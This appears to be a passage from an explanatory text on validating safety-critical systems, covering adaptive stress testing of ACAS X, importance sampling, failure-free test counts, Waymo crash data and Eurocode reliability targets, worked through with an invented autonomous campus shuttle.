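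A search that keeps only improvements can get stuck. It may settle on a slippery path that brings the margin down to +0.1 and never try the low sun in which the detector misses people completely. To reduce this risk, simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey by Corso and colleagues, sometimes accepts a worse run. It accepts one with probability exp(−β(ρ_new − ρ_old)), where testers can raise β as the search goes on. With β = 1, the search would have kept run 3 with a probability of exp(−2), or 14%.

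The real search space is much larger than three numbers. If a simulated pedestrian can walk on, stop or turn back every tenth of a second, there are 3⁵⁰ possible sequences in five seconds, or about 7 × 10²³. Some methods therefore build a sequence step by step and reuse the beginnings of promising runs, while others use reinforcement learning to train an opponent that picks the next disturbance based on the current situation. The margin can also misdirect the search if it combines quantities on different scales and the testers do not know the ranges needed to rescale them.

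If 10,000 such runs produce no violation, the testers have learned less than they might expect, because the search may have used 9,000 of them on slippery paths. Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures for this problem, such as the size of the largest region of conditions that nobody has tested. These measures are worth computing, but they cover only the conditions on the testers' list. If no simulated pedestrian uses a wheelchair, the search will miss every failure that involves a wheelchair, even if coverage is close to 100%.

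The testers can also check the search itself by planting faults in copies of the planner, such as making it ignore anyone who approaches from the left at dusk, and seeing whether the search finds them. If it misses three of ten planted faults, it has probably missed real ones too. Finding all ten is some evidence that the search works, though real faults may be harder to find than the ones people think of planting.

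A successful search returns individual failures, and an engineer still has to work out what they have in common. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, presents a method that instead describes failures with temporal-logic formulas about the disturbances. For the shuttle, a description such as "the pedestrian appears less than 12 metres ahead while the deceleration is below 2.1" would be much more useful than forty separate runs.

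### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest margin has no reason to prefer ordinary behaviour. It may return a pedestrian who sprints onto the path, turns round twice and lies down. Adaptive stress testing, the method of Lee and colleagues, looks for the most likely failure instead. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances and receives a reward at each step:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

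Here R_E is a fixed bonus, d is how far the run stayed from a failure, and p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of the disturbance x_t in the situation s_t. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them, so the agent gets a higher reward for a likely sequence of disturbances than for an unlikely one.

Suppose that each second a simulated pedestrian walks on with probability 0.9, stops with probability 0.08 or turns back with probability 0.02. If she walks for three seconds and stops for one, the natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.84. If she walks for two seconds and turns back twice, they add up to −8.03, which makes that sequence about 180 times less likely. If both sequences end in a close pass, which counts as a failure, the first scores higher. If she walks on for all four seconds and the run ends 2 metres short of a failure, the logarithms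 add up to −0.42, and subtracting the distance gives −2.42. Without a failure bonus, R_E, this harmless run would score higher than either failure, so R_E has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent aircraft collisions. It advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers received prototypes as finished programs and could not see their internal state, so the search chose only the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds.

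The search keeps a tree of the seeds it has tried. It starts each run at the beginning of the encounter and picks the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where Q is the average reward that followed this branch so far, N is the number of visits to the current point, n is the number of times the search took this branch, and c sets how much it explores. A branch that the search has rarely tried gets a large second term and so another chance. From time to time the search adds a new seed. When it leaves the known part of the tree, it continues with random seeds until the encounter ends, and then updates Q for every branch on the way.

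The search looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found them in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 iterations each. Neither figure is a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the search then made each encounter as difficult as it could. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

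In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the aircraft advised to climb was by then the lower one. The three-aircraft series revealed a design flaw. The systems coordinate in pairs to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and followed the same vertical rate towards each other. The developers already knew about this flaw, but the search found it without any hint, which is good evidence that the method can discover new ones.

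Many of the other failures required very odd pilot behaviour. Some pilots first manoeuvred against the advice and then obeyed it, and others suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that real pilots get. The "most likely" failure is most likely only according to p(x), which is usually least reliable for rare behaviour.

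Repairing such failures anyway can be harmful. ACAS X could step in earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts. If the shuttle's developer made it brake for everyone who could leap in front of it, standing passengers would fall more often. Somebody therefore has to decide which failures are realistic. The developer should not decide alone, because it has a motive to call an embarrassing failure unrealistic. People who know the campus could decide by watching an animation of the run, and they should record why they dismissed each failure.

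Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding cases where one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only the older system, TCAS, did. ACAS X also did better in plain simulations, the largest of which had 75 million encounters, reducing the probability of a near-collision by between 17% and 54%. The plain simulations are better evidence for that ranking, because the number of failures a search finds also depends on the search. The side-by-side search would be a good way for the shuttle's developer to find encounters that a new release handles worse than the old one.

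### Measuring a rare failure

The obvious way to estimate the failure rate is to simulate encounters as they occur on the campus and count the violations. With N independent runs and a true rate P, the typical error relative to P is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N P}}$$

Estimating a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs. About 100 of those runs, give or take 10, would contain violations, and the rest would contribute almost nothing to the estimate. At one run per second, a single computer would need about twelve days.

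Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for it. The testers draw the conditions from a different distribution q, under which dangerous encounters are common, and weight each violation by how much they exaggerated its frequency:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\rho(x_i) < 0\}$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on the campus runs onto the path without looking, and the testers make half of the simulated pedestrians do so. A violation with a runner then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and one with a walker has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In 10,000 runs, half with runners and half with walkers, the testers see 200 violations, all with runners. The estimate is 200 × 0.002/10,000, or 4 in 100,000, and its error appears to be about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 5 million runs to reach the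 same error.

The 7% understates the uncertainty, because the testers measured the danger to runners accurately but know little about the danger to everyone else. If just one of the 5,000 walkers had also suffered a close pass, the estimate would have risen from 4 to 24 in 100,000, well above the university's limit. Zero violations among 5,000 walkers is also statistically compatible with a rate as high as 60 in 100,000.

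They can fix this by simulating more ordinary encounters. If another 100,000 runs with walkers produced no violation, walkers would contribute at most 3.7 in 100,000 and runners at most 4.6, each with 97.5% confidence. Their combined contribution would then be below 1 in 10,000 with at least 95% confidence. This would take about 110,000 simulated runs in total.

Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning sign and also give the ideal choice of q. It would produce only failures, in proportion to how likely each one is:

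$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\rho(x) < 0\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

Every run would then have the weight P_fail, so a single run would give the exact answer. Testers can't use this distribution because it depends on P_fail, which they are trying to estimate, but they can approximate it. In the cross-entropy method, they simulate a batch of runs, select those with the lowest margins, shift q towards the conditions in those runs, and repeat.

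A failure type that the search missed can distort the estimate in the same way. If the search never found the low sun that blinds the detector, q will probably produce few encounters with low sun. Most batches will then contain no such failure, and their estimates will look precise but be too low. If q excludes low sun altogether, no number of runs will reveal the error. So q must give every possible failure some chance of appearing, and it seems prudent to leave a good share of the runs to plain sampling.

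The result also depends directly on p. If 3 in 1,000 pedestrians run, rather than 1, the estimate for runners triples to 12 in 100,000 and the shuttle is over the limit. The testers can recalculate the weights without repeating the simulation once a few weeks of silent running have shown how people on the campus behave.

### How many encounters are enough

Showing that a rate is below a limit takes far fewer encounters than measuring the rate to within 10%. If each encounter ends in a close pass with probability p, independently of the others, then n encounters all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The university wants a shuttle at the limit to pass with a probability of at most 5%, so

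$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.0001 this gives 29,956 encounters without a violation. At 500 encounters a day, that is 60 days of driving. For small p the number is roughly 3/p, or 4.6/p for 99% confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an annex of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists such numbers of failure-free hours and failure-free demands for existing software.

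General-purpose formulas in the literature can require far more testing than necessary. For a test without failures, the survey by Corso and colleagues gives Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 184 million encounters with the university's numbers. That is about 6,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires, because the inequality, though correct, doesn't use the fact that the failures are rare.

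A test plan can also allow for violations:

| Violations allowed | Encounters needed | Days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 60 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 95 |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 126 |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for zero violations, see one, and then extend the test to 47,400 encounters in the hope of seeing no more. A shuttle exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The testers can keep the option of continuing if the plan includes it from the beginning and requires somewhat more encounters.

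The zero-violation test also fails many shuttles that meet the limit. A shuttle with half the permitted violation rate would pass only 22% of the time, and it would need a rate of about 1 in 280,000 to pass with 90% probability. Failing this short test therefore does not show that a shuttle is unsafe. A developer who expects to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a longer test that permits several violations.

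### What the calculation assumes

The formula doesn't account for where the encounters come from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of later use, and that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose a shuttle fails in 1 of 500 dusk encounters and never at other times. If 5% of encounters happen at dusk, its failure rate is exactly at the limit. If the test runs in early summer and only 1% of its encounters are at dusk, the shuttle has a 55% chance of passing the zero-violation test instead of 5%.

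Testers can easily overlook a lack of independence because it doesn't change the number of encounters. Suppose the 29,956 encounters involve the same 300 students, each about 100 times, and whether the detector fails depends entirely on the person's height and clothing, which stay the same all term. The test then provides only as much information as 300 independent encounters and supports a limit of about 1 in 100. Simulations have the same problem when testers replay 100 recorded scenes 300 times each with slightly different noise. Real encounters will fall between full independence and this degree of repetition, and testers can get some idea of where by checking whether low margins cluster on particular people, days or places.

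The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. If a violation occurs on day 50 and the developer changes the planner, the next encounter tests a different shuttle, so strictly the count goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no upper limit on how much worse this can make the system, and that only a long period without failures can give confidence in the repair.

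A developer may argue that a small change, such as a corrected map, leaves the old results valid. That can be reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on the argument about the change, and the number 29,956 no longer means what it did. The argument is weak for a retrained detector, because retraining can alter the output for any image.

A repair also needs testing on failures the developer hasn't seen. Suppose the search finds 40 close passes, the developer retrains the detector on all of them, and the new version passes all 40. It may have learned to handle late pedestrians on wet paths, or only those particular images. To find out, the testers could give the developer 20 of the cases and hide the rest. If the new version handles all 20 of the first group but only 11 of the hidden ones, the repair has only partly generalised. Once the developer learns the details of the hidden cases,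 they can no longer test this, and even a perfect score on them covers only the types of failure the search had already found.

Repeated attempts at the final test have a similar effect. If a developer submits five versions, all exactly at the limit, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass the 5% test. The university should therefore ask how many versions have already failed and require a longer test for later attempts.

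### One failure in a billion hours

Statistical testing cannot reach the strictest targets. By the 3/p rule, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence requires about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is often cited for this figure, but its example is ten times as strict because it sets a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole 10-hour mission. In that example, the first failure would take about 10 billion hours to appear, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

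A target of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years. The probability that some critical system fails is higher, because each aircraft has many of them.

Some engineers hoped to shorten the test by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

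Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. In their example from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Better statistical methods would not help, because the failures contain too little information.

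Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a short article written 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. They say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each run are right. If there is a 2% chance that the judging program overlooks some type of close pass, a billion more runs will not remove that 2%. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. How much testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

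Their original paper says that there was no way to validate such extreme requirements in complex software, and they still held that view in 2011. Society can do without such a system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. The university's limit of 1 in 10,000 encounters is far less strict, so a statistical demonstration is still feasible for the shuttle.

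### What 271 million miles can settle

Waymo has the largest published record of a learned driving system in real traffic. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance, adjusted for where in each area its cars drive. The counts below include rounded values and some calculated from Waymo's published rates:

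| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Crash with serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Head-on crash in which an airbag opens | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the reduction in injury crashes. This holds even for the serious ones, because only three occurred when 58 would have been expected. If the 58 is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

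Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistical comparison. If comparable human drivers were involved in, say, one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous would be expected to have 2.7 fatal crashes over 271 million miles, but would have none about 7% of the time. Even a record of no fatal crashes would therefore fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

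Dividing the data by city creates the same problem. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death in the Atlanta area, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no better than them would have a 15% chance of recording zero. The Atlanta result is consistent with those from the other cities but adds little evidence.

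Dividing the data by software version also shrinks the sample. Waymo pools all its releases, which shows how its service has affected safety so far, but many different systems drove those miles. If a new release drove 10 million miles, one would expect about 38 injury crashes at the human rate and 7 at Waymo's, a difference that would be easy to detect. But one would expect only 2 crashes with serious injury or death at the human rate, so seeing none would prove little. Waymo says that the record does not establish whether its cars are safe enough, and that it uses other methods to decide on each release beforehand.

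The comparison is Waymo's own, though other researchers can reproduce it from public data, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has made a separate one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS result: 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's figure of 82%. In Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard.

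Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that "human drivers" include people in old cars and people looking at their phones, so much of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. Waymo can partly answer this with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than among drivers of recent car models. Automatic braking therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference, though the comparison still includes distracted drivers.

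Infobae also quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who says that aggregate figures can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases and minor incidents. The 82% can be correct, and the average over 271 million miles excellent, even if the cars handle one rare situation badly every time. The company's comparison also covers only ordinary streets, with no motorways and hardly any snow. To find rare situations that the cars handle badly, engineers need to search for them rather than add more miles.

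The university would face the same limits on a much smaller scale. Suppose 1 in 200 close passes injures someone. At the ten close passes a year that the specification permits, the shuttle would injure one person every 20 years, which is too rare for any trial to measure. Counting close passes instead would allow a test of two or three months, provided that fewer close passes mean fewer injuries. A shuttle that made fewer close passes but at higher speed could injure just as many people, so the testers should record the speed and distance of every close pass.

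## Margins and design codes from civil engineering

Civil engineers build most bridges only once and need to know beforehand that each will stand, so they rely on margins rather than counts of failures. They estimate the load a bridge will have to bear and the load it can bear, and require a gap between the two that is large compared with their uncertainty. This approach could save the invented shuttle's testers a lot of work. Close passes are rare, but the testers can measure a distance in every encounter, and a few hundred distances might show that the shuttle detects people early enough.

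### From one safety factor to several

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load engineers expect it to bear. *Factors of safety* (Dr. Drang, 2025), a structural engineer's blog post, gives the example of a wire rope that can hold 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000, a factor of about 5.2. Most parts can fail in several ways, each with its own factor. A steel beam, for example, can bend permanently, twist sideways, buckle where it is thin or tear at its bolts.

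The term "safety factor" probably dates from 1729, according to *The theory of homogeneity of nonlinear structural systems* (Bakeer, 2022). For most of its history, engineers chose the factor from experience, including experience of failures. According to a slide from a USENIX computing conference, a quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed, and the remedies included margins of three to six times the calculated load. Taras (2021) shows in a history of steel design that designers were using a factor of around 1.7 by about 1950.

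A single factor treats all uncertainties alike, although engineers know the weight of a concrete deck much better than the weight of the largest crowd that will ever stand on it. From the 1970s, design codes began to replace it with limit states and partial factors. A limit state is the boundary beyond which a structure no longer meets a requirement. CEN's *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), a draft of the leading standard in Europe's design codes, the Eurocodes, distinguishes ultimate limit states, such as collapse, from serviceability limit states, such as vibration that makes people uncomfortable. In a simple case, the check against collapse is

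$$\gamma_G\,G_k + \gamma_Q\,Q_k \le \frac{R_k}{\gamma_M}$$

Here G_k is the permanent load, Q_k the variable load and R_k the strength. These "characteristic" values are often already conservative. Typically, only 5% of specimens fall below the characteristic strength, and the characteristic variable load has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. The partial factors γ then increase the loads and reduce the strength.

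Suppose a concrete column carries 40 tonnes of footbridge and up to 60 tonnes of people. The Eurocodes recommend multiplying permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.50, so the column must bear 1.35 × 40 + 1.50 × 60 = 144 tonnes. The column's characteristic strength is divided by γ_M, which is 1.5 for concrete in compression. A column with a characteristic strength of 220 tonnes therefore passes, because 220/1.5 is about 147 tonnes.

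### The reliability index

Partial factors do not directly show how likely a failure is. To calculate that, engineers treat the strength R and the load S as random quantities, and failure means that R − S is negative. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, with means μ and standard deviations σ, then

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}, \qquad P_{\text{fail}} = \Phi(-\beta)$$

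The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations by which the average margin exceeds zero, and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Designers can also start with a target β and calculate the dimensions needed to reach it. In a teaching example from *Structural Safety Criteria* (Köhler, 2025), a rod carries an average load of 1 kilonewton, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Each square millimetre of the rod can bear 1 kilonewton on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The rod needs a cross-section of about 2.6 square millimetres to reach β = 3.8.

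The CEN draft gives these targets for ultimate limit states, which individual countries may change:

| Consequences of failure | β over 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years | β over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,000 | 4.2 |
| Normal | 3.8 | about 1 in 14,000 | 4.7 |
| Higher | 4.3 | about 1 in 120,000 | 5.2 |

The invented shuttle's limit of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to β = 3.72, close to the middle row. However, the structure's probability covers 50 years, while the shuttle would have 100,000 encounters a year, each with its own chance of a close pass. Anyone who quotes a β therefore has to say what period or event it refers to.

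Targets can also depend on what safety costs. *Target Reliability*, a set of recommendations from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), suggests a one-year β for buildings with moderate consequences of failure, such as offices, of 4.4 if extra safety is cheap and 3.3 if it is expensive. The lower target tolerates a failure probability about a hundred times higher. The recommendations also set a higher target for parts that would collapse without warning than for parts that would give warning. By the same reasoning, the university could more readily accept a detector whose range shrinks gradually as the light fades than one that suddenly stops detecting people, because the planner can respond to a gradual loss by slowing down.

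### How code writers choose the factors

Designers of ordinary buildings never calculate β. Code writers do it for them when they calibrate the partial factors. They select a representative set of structures, design each one with trial factors, calculate its β, and adjust the factors to minimise

$$D = \sum_i w_i\,(\beta_i - \beta_{\text{target}})^2$$

where the weight w_i reflects how important structure i is in practice.

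*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) applied the existing factors to 810 design cases with different materials, failure modes and loads. With the most cautious of three permitted formulas, the average β was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, corresponding to failure probabilities between about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. Using a separate factor for each kind of load almost halved the spread. These factors were 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow.

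The code writers nevertheless kept 1.35 and 1.50. In the slides *EN 1990 Eurocode*, Formichi (2025), who chairs the responsible committee, quotes three reasons for caution from a background report: the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record of existing structures shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. The second reason seems the strongest. Köhler and colleagues also note that nobody has reported higher failure rates in the roughly 20 years the Eurocodes have been in use.

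The record matters because, according to CEN, the calculated probabilities are not directly related to observed failure rates, which human error strongly influences. The targets also come partly from older practice. If engineers regard the safety of an existing code as satisfactory, CEN tells code writers to use its average β as the target for the new one. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) reports that codes had no formal targets before 1970. The target of 3.8 therefore rests partly on the many structures that engineers had already built under other rules and that stayed up.

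### Errors, proof loads and collapses

Partial factors do not cover gross human error. If the designer of the column enters 6 tonnes of people instead of 60, the factored load is only 63 tonnes. A column with a characteristic strength of 94.5 tonnes would pass, but could fail under the real load of 100. CEN therefore relies on checking. Designers check all their own work, and someone independent also checks it if the structure's failure would have normal or higher consequences. Where appropriate, the checker makes separate calculations rather than reading through the designer's. A comparable error in the hypothetical shuttle would be a camera mounted at the wrong angle, which no margin calculated from the correct angle would cover.

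Engineers can also test an existing bridge by proof loading, which means placing a heavy known load on it to see whether it holds. Suppose they estimate a bridge's strength at 250 tonnes with a standard deviation of 40, which leaves a 2.3% chance that it is below 170. If the bridge carries 170 tonnes without damage, they can rule out strengths below that, apart from measurement error. TRB's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* recommends load tests where calculation cannot give a satisfactory answer.

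A proof load test can damage the bridge, so engineers increase the load in steps and watch for cracks and strain. *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing* (de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues, 2025) shows how to also use these measurements as evidence of the bridge's reliability. In two case studies, combining them with laboratory tests on similar parts justified reducing the test load by 20% and 25%. The reduction depends on how closely the laboratory parts resemble those in the bridge.

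The testers could give the shuttle a proof test by sending a dummy in a dark coat across a wet path at dusk, but they would learn less from it than from a proof test of a bridge. A bridge that bears 170 tonnes will normally bear 100 tonnes in the same position, whereas a detector that finds a person in a dark coat may still miss one in a yellow raincoat with an umbrella. The bridge's strength also barely changes from day to day, so one test is good evidence of its strength the next day, while a single successful test of the shuttle provides only one value of a detection distance that varies from one encounter to the next.

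Some collapses have shown engineers that their codes left out a type of failure. On 16 May 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in London, blew out load-bearing wall panels. The floors above lost their support and fell, bringing down the corner of the building below. Four people died. The rules of the time did not cover such a chain of failures, so a building could comply with them and still collapse this way. In 1970 Britain changed its building regulations to require that taller buildings limit the spread of a collapse after local damage.

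Formichi shows Ronan Point in his slides on the new Eurocode, which explicitly requires "robustness", meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause disproportionate damage. Larger factors on the familiar loads could not have replaced this requirement. Dr. Drang makes a similar point about the Tacoma Narrows bridge, where engineers missed a failure mode because they did not understand the load. He calls it a failure of the entire profession rather than of particular engineers.

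### The shuttle as a structure

For the invented shuttle, let the "strength" be the distance at which it detects a pedestrian, with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 3. The "load" is the distance it needs to stop, including the 1-metre clearance, with a mean of 8 metres and a standard deviation of 1.5. The specification's figure of 9 metres was for full speed, but the shuttle often drives more slowly. The safety factor is 20/8 = 2.5, which sounds comfortable. The reliability index is

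$$\beta = \frac{20 - 8}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1.5^2}} = \frac{12}{3.35} = 3.58$$

This gives a failure probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, so the shuttle misses the requirement. It would meet the requirement if the mean detection distance rose from 20 metres to about 20.5, or if the detector became slightly more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 3 metres to 2.85.

The safety factor alone does not show this. If the standard deviations were 2 metres and 1 metre, the factor would still be 2.5, but β would be 5.4 and the failure probability about 1 in 25 million.

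The calculation could also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the testers measure both distances in 400 encounters. Because their estimates contain error, an average detection distance of 20.5 metres would not be enough, but with an average a little over 21 metres and the same standard deviations, they could claim β above 3.72 with 95% confidence. The test that counts close passes needs 29,956 encounters to support the same claim. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the distances follow a normal distribution far beyond the values anyone has measured.

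### When one encounter in a hundred is different

Now let low sun reduce the mean detection distance to 8 metres in 1% of encounters, with the same standard deviation. In those encounters the average margin is zero, so the shuttle comes too close half the time. The overall failure probability is

$$0.99 \times 0.00017 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0052$$

or about 0.5%, fifty times the limit. The usual summary numbers hardly reveal this. Over all encounters, the mean detection distance is 19.9 metres instead of 20 and the standard deviation 3.2 instead of 3. If the developer put these numbers into the formula for β, it would give a failure probability of 4 in 10,000, while the true figure is 52 in 10,000.

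More margin in ordinary conditions would not reduce the failure probability. It would remain 0.5% even with a camera that detected people at 25 metres on average but still at 8 metres in low sun. Slowing down would help only a little, because even a shuttle that could stop instantly would need 1 metre of clearance, and in about 1% of low-sun encounters it would detect the pedestrian less than 1 metre away. Those cases alone would use up nearly the whole allowance. The university would have to exclude low sun from the operating domain or have the developer fix the detector.

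A careful tester would probably notice this problem in 400 encounters, since about four of them would involve low sun. If the problem affected only 1 encounter in 1,000, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no cases in the sample. Even at that rate, the shuttle would have at least five times the permitted number of close passes.

Structural engineers know this weakness of their method. In *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, Croce, Formichi and Landi calculated β for a two-storey steel frame with several distributions of wind speed. A heavy-tailed distribution, which makes extreme winds more likely, gave a much lower β than the two usual ones. CEN requires designers to consider everyday use, construction, accidents and earthquakes as separate situations rather than average over them. The shuttle's testers could likewise consider noon, dusk and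 low sun separately, but they can only do this for conditions they have thought of.

The formula also assumes that load and strength are independent, which Dr. Drang gives as a reason for having separate factors for them. That assumption is usually reasonable for a floor, because the size of the crowd doesn't depend on the strength of the steel. But rain both makes pedestrians harder to see and lengthens the shuttle's stopping distance. If the shuttle's two distances had a correlation of −0.5, β would fall from 3.58 to 3.02 and the failure probability would rise to about 12 in 10,000. The testers should therefore measure both distances in the same encounters and look at the difference directly.

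### Safety reserves in machine learning

Researchers tried to carry margins over to machine learning a decade ago. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, distinguish risk, where the probabilities of outcomes are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where they are not. Ordinary training reduces the average loss and so deals only with risk. Among their remedies for uncertainty are "safety reserves", modelled on the safety factor and on its additive counterpart, the difference between strength and load. Let θ describe whatever is uncertain about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) the expected loss of model h, and R*(θ) the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve if they knew θ. Developers then choose the model that minimises one of

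$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

The two detectors compared earlier illustrate the rule. Detector A did better at dusk, and detector B did better by day. Suppose they are the only models available and the share of dusk images, θ, is between 1% and 20%. A's worst ratio is at 1% dusk, where it makes 1.11 times as many errors as B. B's worst ratio is at 20%, where it makes 1.36 times as many errors as A. The rule selects A because its worst ratio is lower, although B had the better average on the original test set.

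This improves on the plain average, but it is not an engineering safety factor, which for a bridge compares its strength with the load it must bear. The ratio of 1.11 compares A with the best alternative, and A is still wrong on 10.4% of the images when a fifth of them show dusk. If every available model is poor, the least bad one still has a ratio of 1. The method also provides no margin for conditions left out of θ, such as fog.

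Dan Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, places AI within safety engineering, alongside aeroplanes and nuclear power plants. It discusses design principles that make AI systems safer and easier to control, then turns to improbable events with severe consequences and to "black swans", which are essentially unpredictable. A calculated margin protects only against the events included in the calculation, so a system needs other protections, such as redundancy, against the rest.

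AI developers have also used safety buffers in their own rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. The policy aimed to set the warning level low enough that a model below it would not become dangerous even with six times the effective compute. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly used alert thresholds meant to give notice before a model could reach a critical level between two rounds of tests. Anthropic has since revised its policy several times, so its numbers here illustrate the idea rather than current practice.

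A buffer of six with a test at every factor of four leaves a ratio of 1.5 in reserve. This resembles a partial factor, but code writers can calculate how reliable a factor of 1.5 makes a concrete column because they know how much concrete strength and crowd loads vary. Nobody has comparable data on how much dangerous capability varies at a given level of compute, so the AI buffer's ratio does not correspond to any known probability. The pace of improvement can also change. According to METR's fit to OpenAI's record, three months between tests covered about seven times as much improvement in pretraining loss after February 2026 as before. Such buffers are still better than none because they prompt developers to act before a model reaches the dangerous level.

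### Where a comparable load exists

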